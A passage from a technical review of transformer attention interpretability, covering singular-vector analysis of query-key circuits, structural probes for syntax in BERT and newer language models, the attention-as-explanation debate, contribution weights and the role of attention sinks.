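Most of the resulting signals used only one singular direction. The circuits were smaller than those from a 2025 version of the method, which worked with scores before the softmax. On the Mary-and-John task, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

Tracing prompts separately revealed differences that averaging could hide. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In both groups, the same head in layer 9 moved the answer to the output, but it received different signals. When the right name came second in the first clause, four earlier heads marked it with a signal automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair", whereas the layer 9 head relied on more general cues about sentence structure when the right name came first.

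A language model wrote those descriptions after reading the texts in which each signal was strongest. A second step tested whether each description fitted those texts better than random ones. With false discoveries limited to 5%, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues describe these interpretations as suggestive because a language model judged them. The test also shows only that a description fits better than chance, so a rather vague description can pass.

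### How much of its rank does a head use?

Different token pairs can draw on different directions, so a head may need many pairs overall even if each score needs few. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, measured this from the weights. In Gemma 3-4B-IT, where a head can have up to 256 pairs, the median head reached 90% of the sum of its squared singular values with 70, and heads differed strongly. If a head keeps only its first r pairs, each score changes by at most

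σᵣ₊₁ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ / √d

This count leaves out normalisation, RoPE and, above all, the inputs. A pair can have a large singular value and still have no effect. If every token extends equally far along vₖ, the pair adds the same amount to every score in a row, and softmax cancels it. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, therefore rank pairs by

σₖ √(variance along uₖ × variance along vₖ)

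where the variances measure how much the tokens of real inputs differ along each direction.

They tested the ranking by deleting low-ranked pairs from models without retraining them. In the last four of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers, heads needed an average of 49, 38 or 29 of their 64 pairs to keep 90%, 80% or 70% of the total importance. With only those pairs kept, the model's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) on a question-answering test was 83.2, 83.1 and 82.9 respectively, compared with 83.0 for the full model, so removing more than half the rank in these layers barely changed the score.

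By contrast, keeping 70% of the importance in layers 5 to 8 lowered F1 to 52.2, and doing so in the first four layers lowered it to 77.1. The layers whose rank could be reduced with little loss also varied by task. They were early or middle layers for sentiment, image classification and text generation, and late layers for question answering and for labelling every part of an image. In Llama-2-7B, keeping 90% of the importance in layers 9 to 12 raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, but doing so in layers 5 to 8 raised it to 8.11.

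The variance-based ranking, which takes the inputs into account, worked much better than ranking by singular value. On a second question-answering dataset, RoBERTa scored 59.8 after deletions in layers 5 to 8 with the variance-based ranking and 20.7 with the singular-value ranking, even though the singular-value ranking kept about ten more pairs per head.

However, the formula can give zero importance to a pair that affects attention. If every attending token has the same nonzero component along uₖ while the attended tokens differ along vₖ, the variance on the query side is zero, and so is the pair's importance. The pair's contribution still differs from one attended token to another, so softmax doesn't cancel it. Such a pair makes all tokens attend more to the same targets, which is how attention sinks behave. The retained ranks may therefore leave out pairs that help a head attend to a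 sink.

### Queries and keys in one picture

AttentionViz, a visualisation tool by Yeh and colleagues, plots queries and keys as points in one space, with one plot per head. Ideally, a query lies near the keys it attends to, but raw queries and keys often don't fit this pattern because they can form separate clouds or differ greatly in length. The tool therefore makes two adjustments that don't change any attention weights.

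The first adjustment moves all keys by the same vector w until the key and query clouds have the same centre. This adds q · w to every score for query q, which leaves the attention weights unchanged after softmax. The second adjustment multiplies all queries by a number c and all keys by 1/c, which leaves every dot product the same. For example, a query at (10, 0) has dot products of 1 and 0 with keys at (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but its distances from them are 9.9 and 10.0, so the plot would hardly distinguish the keys. Setting c = 0.1 moves the query to (1, 0) and the keys to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products are still 1 and 0, but the distances are now 0 and 1.41.

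Yeh and colleagues chose c to make distance match dot product as closely as possible, giving extra weight to close pairs. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product was −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2. A correlation of −1 would mean a smaller distance always goes with a larger dot product. These distances are measured between queries and keys after the adjustments, so the correlations don't conflict with the weak link between attention and distances between embeddings.

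In plots of queries and keys, the spirals in layer 3 of BERT come from heads that attend by position, for example to the next token, and small separate clumps indicate even stricter positional patterns. Where queries and keys overlap closely, tokens tend to attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word. In a vision transformer, one head arranged image patches by brightness and another by hue.

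The plot is still one of many possible ones, because stretching the queries along one axis and shrinking the keys along that axis by the same factor would change the shapes in the plot but not the attention.

### Are the directions features?

Researchers call a direction a feature if it has a consistent meaning and the model uses it. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when we should expect singular directions to be features. They trained a small network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, along with a head that had to attend whenever the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. These two features lined up with the first singular pair, and the other 18 moved to directions at right angles to them. In a larger version, the head needed 40 of 100 features, and all 40 lined up with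 singular directions.

They also proved what happens for a single pair of features that don't adapt to the head. If the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the query token and x₁ is the one that matters, the query direction after training is proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹ x₁

This equals the direction of x₁ if the features spread evenly over the space, but otherwise it can differ considerably. For example, if the earlier vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6) are the only two features and a is the one that matters, the formula gives (0.6, −0.8). This vector has a cosine of 0.6 with a and 0 with b. It is the direction that best distinguishes the two features, but reading it as the direction of a itself would give an error of 53 degrees.

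Perfect alignment is also harder in a real model than in a network with one head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with up to 64 query directions each, or up to 9,216 in total, but its embeddings have only 768 entries, so features that suit one head can't all be orthogonal to those that suit the others. The evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect because their true features are unknown. Their scores depend on few pairs, as they should under alignment, but other arrangements of features might have the same effect.

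The singular vector pairs are unique only if all the singular values differ, and even then both vectors in a pair can change sign together. If two values are equal, any joint rotation of the two pairs gives the same M. For example, if both singular values in the two-pair example were 4, then (u₁ + u₂)/√2 with (v₁ + v₂)/√2, and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 with (v₁ − v₂)/√2, would be equally valid pairs. If the values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions by a large angle. The SVD also requires the u vectors to be orthogonal to one another, and likewise the v vectors, but a model's features may not be orthogonal.

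Interventions show that the directions matter, but not which axes are the right ones. Franco and Crovella subtracted a head's signal from the output of an earlier head, or added it a second time. Removing the signal made the model worse at choosing "Mary" for almost all the connections they tested, and boosting it generally helped. The embeddings changed very little, with the cosine similarity between the original and modified versions usually above 0.999. For comparison, they also intervened on the same number of the head's other singular directions, chosen at random.

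This control shows that the selected pairs matter more than the rest, but not that each selected direction is a feature, because removing a group of directions has the same effect whichever axes are chosen within the group. The swaps by Lee and colleagues have the same limit. ACC++ signals are more specific because most involve a single direction. But the method selects signals by whether removing them lowers the attention weight, so the drop in weight isn't independent evidence. A better test is the model's final answer, which often changed measurably when Franco and colleagues removed the signals.

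Because RoPE gives a head a different bilinear form at each distance, the head's singular directions also depend on distance. Consider a head that uses only the fastest-turning pair of entries and matches each query direction with the same key direction at distance zero. At a distance of three tokens, the rotation is three radians, or 172 degrees, so the best-matching key direction is almost the opposite one. Rotation changes how query directions pair with key directions, but Sanyal and colleagues point out that it never lets a head read embedding directions outside those that Q and K already cover. A pair of query and key directions whose contribution softmax would have cancelled without rotation can become a preference for certain distances.

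For models with RoPE, ACC++ moves the rotation into the embeddings, which avoids a separate decomposition for each distance. A single M then gives the correct score for every pair of positions. However, its singular directions apply to the transformed embeddings, so one fixed direction there can correspond to different directions in the original embedding at different positions.

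## Do attention patterns and embeddings record the same sentence structure?

In BERT, the embeddings and the attention weights both carry much of a sentence's grammatical structure, and simple classifiers trained on either recover roughly similar amounts of it. The two may still disagree about individual words. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here extracts grammar from both in a single model, so it remains open whether they agree in newer language models.

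### A tree in the embeddings

A dependency tree links every word of a sentence except the root to its parent, the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links from "was" even though the two words are adjacent. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses this sentence to show why the tree could help a model predict text. The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but it means that the chef was out of food.

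Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between embeddings match distances in the tree. Embeddings also hold much besides grammar, so they looked for a matrix B that picks out the relevant part:

tree distance between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' embeddings in one layer, and the matrix B is the structural probe. Training adjusts B, but not the language model, to bring the two sides as close as possible on parsed sentences. The same B is used for every sentence.

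To score the probe, they joined the words of each new sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many of the true links it contained. On newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, the probe found 82.5% of the links with layer 15 of BERT-large and 79.8% with layer 7 of BERT-base. Linking each word to its neighbours found 48.9%. Projecting the embeddings to 64 or 128 dimensions worked as well as using more.

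Distances alone can't show which of two linked words is the parent. A second probe therefore matched the squared length of Bh to a word's depth in the tree. With layer 16 of BERT-large, it picked the correct root in 90.1% of sentences.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, gave a geometric explanation. Put the root at the origin, and place every other word one unit from its parent, in a direction at right angles to all the directions used for other links. In "She gave him flowers", the other three words all depend on "gave":

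gave = (0, 0, 0), she = (1, 0, 0), him = (0, 1, 0), flowers = (0, 0, 1)

The squared distance from "gave" to each of the other words is 1, and between any two of the others it is 1 + 1 = 2. Both equal the number of links between the words. Adding "fresh" before "flowers" requires a fourth direction and puts "fresh" at (0, 0, 1, 1). Its squared distance from "she" is 3, one for each link on the path through "flowers" and "gave". By Pythagoras's theorem, a path of m links always gives a squared distance of m.

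Plain distance cannot represent the structure of even the four-word sentence. "She" and "him" would have to be 2 apart and each 1 from "gave", which is possible only if "gave" lies exactly halfway between them. "Gave" would also have to lie halfway between "she" and "flowers", so "him" and "flowers" would occupy the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

A model wouldn't need to have these directions set in advance, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. With random unit steps in 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between words four links apart averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. To place each word, the model would need only the parent's position and a separate random step. An attention head that attends from words to their parents could in principle supply the parent's position, but Coenen and colleagues didn't test whether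 BERT builds its trees this way.

BERT's trees only approximate the ideal, in which every link has a squared length of 1. In layer 16 of BERT-large, the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the idea that the difference between two linked embeddings encodes their relation. If this held exactly, the embeddings couldn't form an ideal tree. In "The cat chased the mouse", each noun would differ from its "the" by the same vector, so the two determiners would be only as far apart as the two nouns, at a squared distance of 2 instead of 4.

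### Grammar in the attention weights

Coenen and colleagues also looked for grammar in attention. For each ordered pair of tokens in BERT-base, they listed the attention weights from all 144 heads and trained linear classifiers on these lists, again with sentences from the Penn Treebank. One classifier predicted whether a grammatical link joined the two tokens and was right 85.8% of the time. Another identified which of 30 relations joined linked tokens and was right 71.9% of the time.

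They reported no baselines for these figures. Guessing would give 50% on the first task, because half the pairs were linked. Always naming the most common relation would give about 12% on the second. A baseline using the distance between words would also have helped, because linked words tend to be close together. The second classifier recognised 97% of the links between prepositions and their objects but only 8% of those to adverbial clauses.

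*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared attention heads with a baseline that uses only word position. It treated the word that receives the most attention in a head as that head's prediction, and the baseline always chose the word at the best fixed offset. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the baseline. Another linked determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. For nouns that modify other nouns, however, the best head barely beat the baseline, at 70.4% against 70.2%. No single head was accurate across all relations, and the best reached 34.5% overall, against 26.3% for the baseline.

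A head can also be informative for only some words. In the direct-object head, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator token, one of BERT's attention sinks.

Clark and colleagues combined the heads by training a probe that gives each head a weight and predicts every word's parent. A second version uses GloVe vectors, which represent words without context, to adjust these weights for each pair of words. The table shows their results alongside Hewitt and Manning's.

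| Input | Must identify the parent? | Correct links |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from BERT-base, layer 7 | No | 80% |
| Attention weights and GloVe | Yes | 77% |
| Attention weights alone | Yes | 61% |
| GloVe and text distance, without BERT | Yes | 58% |
| Attention weights from a mostly untrained BERT, and GloVe | Yes | 30% |
| Neighbouring words linked, no probe | No | 49% |
| Next word always taken as parent, no probe | Yes | 26% |

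Clark and colleagues took the similar scores of the embedding probe (80%) and the attention probe (77%) as a sign that BERT's embeddings hold little more grammar than its attention weights, but they warned that the scores aren't directly comparable. The embedding probe reads only one layer, while the attention probe reads them all. The attention probe also has the harder task, as the scores without a probe show, because it must predict the direction of each grammatical link, which the embedding probe ignores. Much of the attention probe's accuracy depends on GloVe.

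Two methods can find similar numbers of links without finding the same ones. If one finds 80% of a set of links and the other finds 77%, the share that both find can be anywhere from 57% to 77%. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Coenen and colleagues reported this overlap. Coenen and colleagues also took attention from BERT-base but drew their trees from BERT-large.

### Can a trained probe learn the structure itself?

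A structural probe for BERT-large can have about a million parameters, and it is trained on sentences labeled with their syntax trees. It might learn from these trees that "the" usually attaches to a nearby noun, and then use little from the embeddings beyond the identity and order of the words. Its accuracy would then reflect what the probe learned from the labeled trees rather than what BERT learned about syntax.

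Hewitt and Manning tested this by training the same kind of probe on weaker inputs. The probe found only 26.8% of the links when trained on ELMo word vectors that contain no context. Passing these vectors through an untrained recurrent layer, which mixes in context at random, raised the figure to 59.8%. So the probe can find many of the links without a model that has learned to use context, but BERT-large adds another 23 percentage points.

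Control tasks check whether a probe is memorising labels. They replace the grammatical labels with arbitrary ones, such as a random label for each word in the vocabulary, which the probe can learn only by rote. If the probe does well on grammar but badly on the arbitrary labels, memorisation is unlikely to explain its success. Linear probes generally pass this test, but they may still rely on cues that correlate with grammar, such as how close words are to each other in the text.

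Reading single heads avoids most of this problem because it involves no trained classifier, but it still uses annotated sentences to select heads. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), for example, scores BERT's attention by choosing the most accurate head for each relation. The best scores in any search over many heads may partly reflect luck unless they come from sentences that weren't used to select the heads.

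### Does the model use what a probe can decode?

A probe with perfect controls would show that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probe accuracy is related to grammatical behaviour in 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The behavioural test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

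The structural probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the differences between models, which was not statistically significant. Two other probes did no better. Among the 13 areas of grammar, only agreement between words such as "himself" and their antecedents showed a significant link. Even this may be spurious, because a control probe trained on word meaning also predicted results on one of the grammar tests. Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the crucial link in some difficult constructions, such as the one from subject to verb. The probe's success matched the model's success on the same pair only 40 to 60% of the time.

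These results are evidence against using a probe score to predict how grammatical a model's output will be. They don't show that the models don't use the trees, because comparing scores doesn't involve changing the embeddings.

Timkey and Linzen (2026) intervened on attention in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* Earlier work had identified four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun, "bed". They then compared the probabilities of "blooming", which fits the flower, and "made", which fits the bed. On their scale, 1 means the model responds as if "flower" were the only noun, and 0 means it responds as if "bed" were.

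The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Timkey and Linzen also redirected random sets of four other heads. On the two-word measure, the random sets had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12.3% of resampled comparisons, too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a measure covering all possible next words, this happened in 3.5% of comparisons, below their 5% threshold. They suggest that other parts of the network carry the same information, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. Either way, a head can track grammar closely without the model depending on it. The experiment tested one small model and one construction, so heads for other relations may matter more.

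### Grammar in newer language models

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also trained polar probes, which use the direction between two embeddings to identify the type of grammatical relation. Both kinds of probe found grammatical links far more accurately than distances between the raw embeddings did, but their accuracy fell as the linked words got further apart. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For links ten levels deep in the syntax tree, the probes did no better than the raw embeddings. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy.

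The probes also tended to link the verb to both nouns in sentences as simple as "The mouse by the cat moves". This error was somewhat less common with BERT-large. GPT-2 small mostly gets the subject right in such sentences, judging by Timkey and Linzen's score of 0.94 before any intervention. These are different models, but the contrast suggests that some errors come from the probe and not from the language model. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in their training data join neighbouring words, which could teach a probe to favour links between nearby words. They add that the models may store grammar on a curved surface, which a linear probe would distort.

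The embeddings may also reflect distinctions that a dependency tree leaves out. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) probed subordinate clauses in 13 models and found that, compared with a baseline, a clause's subject and verb were closer together when the verb was finite and further apart when it was an infinitive. The dependency tree doesn't predict this difference. Swapping the activation of the main verb that selects the clause shifted distances within the clause and distances across its boundary in opposite directions, so the geometry depends on that verb. The experiment doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on the geometry.

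*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) adapts Clark and colleagues' attention-based method to models like GPT-2. The adapted method takes the larger of the two attention weights between a pair of words to allow for the causal mask. It covers only relations that involve function words, such as "the" and "of", whereas the structural probes cover whole trees.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) comes closest to linking the evidence from attention patterns and embeddings, but only through a conjecture. Probes on embeddings did worse on relations whose parent words have more varied embeddings, largely independently of text distance. The paper suggests that this may be because such relations are harder for attention heads to encode. Testing this would require measuring both attention patterns and embeddings in the same model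 on the same sentences, then comparing the results for each syntactic link among word pairs the same distance apart.

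## How far does an attended token move the embedding that attends to it?

If the attention weights stay fixed, an attended token moves the embedding by its weight times the length of its projected value, so even a heavily attended token may move it very little if that value is short. Tokens whose projected values point in opposite directions partly cancel each other. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the attention sink usually has a short value that points slightly against those of the other tokens.

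### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output began with models simpler than transformers. Most were BiLSTM text classifiers, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes. In these models, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions, and a single attention layer then combines the vectors of all the words into one weighted average, which determines the prediction.

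Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. One such measure was the gradient, or how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. Across seven classification datasets, the gradient's average rank correlation with the attention weights was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

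They suspected that the recurrent network caused the difference because it mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each position. A weight on the vector at "waste" is therefore also a weight on information from other words. The same problem arises in transformers, where attention has already mixed the embeddings by the second layer.

The second expectation also failed in most cases. In one negative film review, "waste" received a high weight, but shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" gave practically the same prediction. Texts about patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them determine the diagnosis.

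In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. For a stricter test, they trained a second model to match the original's predictions while using different weights throughout a dataset. The second model succeeded, but its weights differed less from the original's than the weights chosen separately for each text.

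Wiegreffe and Pinter then used both sets of weights to guide a small network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes data, the network reached an F1 score of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights for all words. On film reviews, the corresponding scores were 0.905, 0.700 and 0.863. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though the classifier could have reached the same predictions with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights can offer a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that researchers shouldn't treat them as the one faithful account of how the model reached it.

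### Multiplying the weight by the length

A transformer head allows a more exact analysis because its output is a sum with one term per attended token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each term,

αᵢⱼ ‖OVxⱼ‖

in BERT-base, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the projected values' lengths averaged 22% of their mean, so equal weights could produce clearly unequal terms.

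The difference was greatest for separator tokens, which act as attention sinks in BERT. Their attention weights and the lengths of their projected values had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave separators high weights tended to give them short projected values. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues included length, the separators' large share of BERT's attention mostly disappeared.

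Frequent words also had shorter projected values. The rank correlation between frequency rank and length was 0.75, whereas frequency had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06). A plot of the weights alone would not show that common words contribute less in BERT.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested both measures against human annotations of which German word corresponds to which English word. In a translation model, they matched each English word with the German word that had the highest weight or the longest term. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with term lengths, averaged over five training runs. The alignment program fast_align had an error rate of 28.4%. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with term lengths, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of measure.

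### Adding direction

Two long terms that point in opposite directions both seem important by length alone, even if they nearly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore also consider each term's direction relative to the head's output.

Let zⱼ stand for the projected value OVxⱼ. The head's output is oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ zⱼ. Taking the dot product of both sides with oᵢ and dividing by ‖oᵢ‖² gives

1 = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (zⱼ · oᵢ) / ‖oᵢ‖²

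Each term of this sum is the contribution weight of one token. Because a dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine, the contribution weight has three factors:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖zⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(zⱼ, oᵢ)

A token's contribution weight depends on the attention weight, the relative length and the cosine with the output. Contribution weights sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative or greater than 1. A negative weight means that the token pulls against the direction in which the head moves the embedding.

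Suppose a token attends to three others with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The output is (0.06, 0.10), which has a length of about 0.12.

| Attention weight | Projected value | Length of term | Cosine with output | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.14 | −0.51 | −0.62 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The most attended token pulls against the output. Without its term, the output would be (0.2, 0.1) and almost twice as long.

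A token's contribution weight is its share of the final output, so it also depends on the other tokens. If the term of the most attended token disappears, the contribution weight of the token at (0, 1) falls from 0.74 to 0.20, although its own term does not change. The token still moves the embedding by the length of its term, which is 0.10.

For a whole layer, Cunningham and Muça Cirone replace oᵢ with the sum of all the heads' outputs. The contribution weights of all tokens in all heads then sum to 1, so they can be used to compare heads. Attention weights don't measure which head matters more, because they sum to 1 in every head regardless of how much that head adds.

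### Which measure predicts the effect of removing a token?

The removal tests covered Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on mathematical word problems and educational web pages. They had three steps:

1. Score each token in each head by averaging its attention weight, or another measure, over its own position and all later ones.
2. In every layer, set the projected values of a chosen fraction of tokens to zero, either those with the highest scores or those with the lowest.
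3. Measure how much the model's perplexity changes.

A good measure gives high scores to tokens whose removal does a lot of damage and low scores to tokens whose removal does little. Contribution weights did best on both counts, and including direction improved the results more than including length. On question-answering and reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to remove. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show these results as curves and don't give numbers for the gaps.

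The main tests left all sinks in place. When the researchers allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count this against attention weights because the weights rank meaningless tokens first. But by the test's criterion, a measure does better when removing its high-scoring tokens causes more damage. The evidence therefore supports contribution weights as a measure of importance only among tokens other than sinks.

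They also used regression to see how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on educational web pages. Where a row names two factors, the regression used their product.

| Factors | Later tokens | First token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 45% | 8% |
| Relative length | 0% | 3% |
| Cosine with output | 3% | 52% |
| Attention weight and relative length | 58% | 16% |
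| Attention weight and cosine | 83% | 61% |
| Relative length and cosine | 2% | 73% |

For tokens after the first, a high attention weight is a fair sign of a large contribution, and knowing the direction helps more than knowing the length. The attention weight is almost useless for judging the first token's contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token's attention weight averaged 0.63, but its contribution weight averaged only 0.24. The paper lists 0.71 and 0.14 for both the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, so one of these rows may be a mistake.

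A contribution weight is by definition the product of the three factors, so together they would explain 100% of its variation in any model. The regression therefore isn't independent evidence for the measure. Its percentages show only which factors vary most in real text and how they vary together. Only the removal tests compare the measure with something outside its definition, the model's predictions.

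### From the attention output to the whole embedding

A token can contribute a large part of the attention output and still change the embedding only slightly. Adding the output in the example, which has length 0.12, to an embedding of length 10 turns the embedding by less than one degree. Judging a token's effect on the embedding requires the same calculation with the embedding in place of the attention output.

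In *Why bother with geometry?*, Mickus and Vázquez (2023) studied such shares in translation models. They split each embedding in the decoder, the part that produces the translation, into components from the input, the two kinds of attention, the MLPs and the bias terms. They measured each component's relative length and its cosine with the whole embedding. The product of the two has the same form as a contribution weight. Earlier work by Mickus and others used this product as a measure of importance.

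The averages over a whole test set were related to translation quality but were less informative about individual sentences. They could also vary more among three Russian-to-English models that differed only in their random starting values than among models trained on different translation tasks. Shares measured in a single copy of Llama may therefore partly reflect that particular training run, and none of the removal tests compared several runs of the same model.

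### Do the most attended tokens pull in the same direction?

In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) asked whether the terms of the most attended tokens form a separate group. They examined Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and two Gemma models (2B and 7B). They computed each term by multiplying a value by its attention weight, without applying the output matrix, so the lengths and angles can differ from those of projected values.

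For each head, they took the N most attended tokens and added up their terms to obtain a vector s. They then computed two scores:

- Recall is the share of the selected terms that lie closer to s than the nearest unselected term does.
- Precision is the share of selected terms among all terms that lie no further from s than the furthest selected one.

The most attended tokens scored higher than random sets of the same size, especially on recall and for sets of fewer than 16 tokens. However, they didn't form a clean cluster, because many unselected tokens also lay near s and some selected ones lay far away.

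Part of the separation is built into the scores, because s already contains the selected terms. If all the terms were at right angles to one another, the squared distance from s would be ‖s‖² − ‖y‖² for a selected term y and ‖s‖² + ‖y‖² for an unselected one. Every selected term would then be closer to s than every unselected one, so even a random set would get perfect scores. Mudarisov and colleagues therefore ran a control that compares each selected term with the sum of the others. For small and medium N, the selected terms still agreed in direction more than the unselected ones did. Under a stricter test based on distance, the separation disappeared for all but the smallest sets. The evidence thus supports the claim that selected terms tend to point in similar directions, but not that they form a separate group.

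Including the sink made the most attended tokens much harder to separate from the rest. In Llama 3.2 1B, the combined score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the top 16 tokens was about 0.6 without the sink and 0.15 with it. The comparison doesn't isolate the sink's effect, because heads that give the sink a high weight may also differ in other ways.

### Three types of attention head

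Mudarisov and colleagues also sorted heads by where the longest term most often comes from across positions. In "Retriever" heads, it comes most often from the attending token itself, in "Mixer" heads from the first token, and in "Reset" heads from any other token. The table gives the shares on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Retriever (attending token) | Mixer (first token) | Reset (other tokens) |
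|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | 19.9% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1% | 60.0% | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.0% | 41.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 14.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 17.2% | 50.7% | 32.1% |

On Wikipedia articles, no head type's share differed by more than five percentage points, so the shares are fairly stable across texts. They differ greatly between models, even between two Llama models. The high share of Mixer heads shows that the sink can supply the longest term even when its value is short. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.7 and a value one-fifth the usual length still supplies a longer term than any ordinary token with a weight below 0.14.

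The names can be misleading. A head that finds one relevant word far back in the text would count as a Reset head, not a Retriever. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the text would also count as a Reset head, although it does something very different.

A pruning experiment tested whether the types help decide which heads to remove. The researchers measured the damage from removing each head, then ranked the types by average damage and the heads within each type by individual damage. In Llama 2 7B, this method worked best when most heads remained, but simpler rules sometimes did better when few remained. In Mistral 7B, even random removal was competitive or better at intermediate levels of pruning. Because the method also uses the damage from individual heads, its successes aren't evidence for the types alone.

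In Gemma 7B, removing one first-layer head raised the prediction error (the negative log-likelihood of the next token) by 79.8, while removing any other head raised it by at most 1.7. Mudarisov and colleagues kept this head in place for the main comparison. It belongs to the Reset type, and the median increase for Reset heads was close to zero, so a head's type can be a very poor guide to its importance.

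### Are attention sinks idle?

One view is that sinks let a head add almost nothing to the embedding. The head's weights have to sum to 1 even when no token's value is useful, so the head puts most of the weight on a token with a short value. The short projected values of BERT's separators fit this view. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite Clark and colleagues' finding that changing the attention to separators hardly affects BERT's predictions.

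Mudarisov and colleagues report similar evidence from newer models, where sink values are 3 to 10 times shorter than typical values in the same head, even though the sink's embedding is often exceptionally long. (Their lowest median ratio is 0.05, which would mean 20 times shorter.) Removing a head also tended to do less damage if the head attended more to the sink. On OpenWebText, the rank correlation between sink attention and damage was −0.50 in Llama 3.2 1B, −0.39 in Gemma 2B and −0.31 in Mistral 7B, but it was much weaker on Wikipedia articles.

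Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue instead that sinks actively suppress other tokens. In Llama models, the sink's projected value had an average cosine of about −0.2 with the projected values of other tokens, while those values had cosines of about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found cosines of −0.1 to −0.2 between the sink's value and the others in all five of their models. Because ordinary values share a direction, many small attention weights can add up to a noticeable shift in that direction, even if none of the tokens is relevant. A sink that points the other way would cancel part of this shift.

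Let a be the weight on the sink, z₁ its projected value, and w the average of the other projected values, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. The output is then az₁ + (1 − a)w, and its squared length is

‖o‖² = a²‖z₁‖² + 2a(1 − a)(z₁ · w) + (1 − a)²‖w‖²

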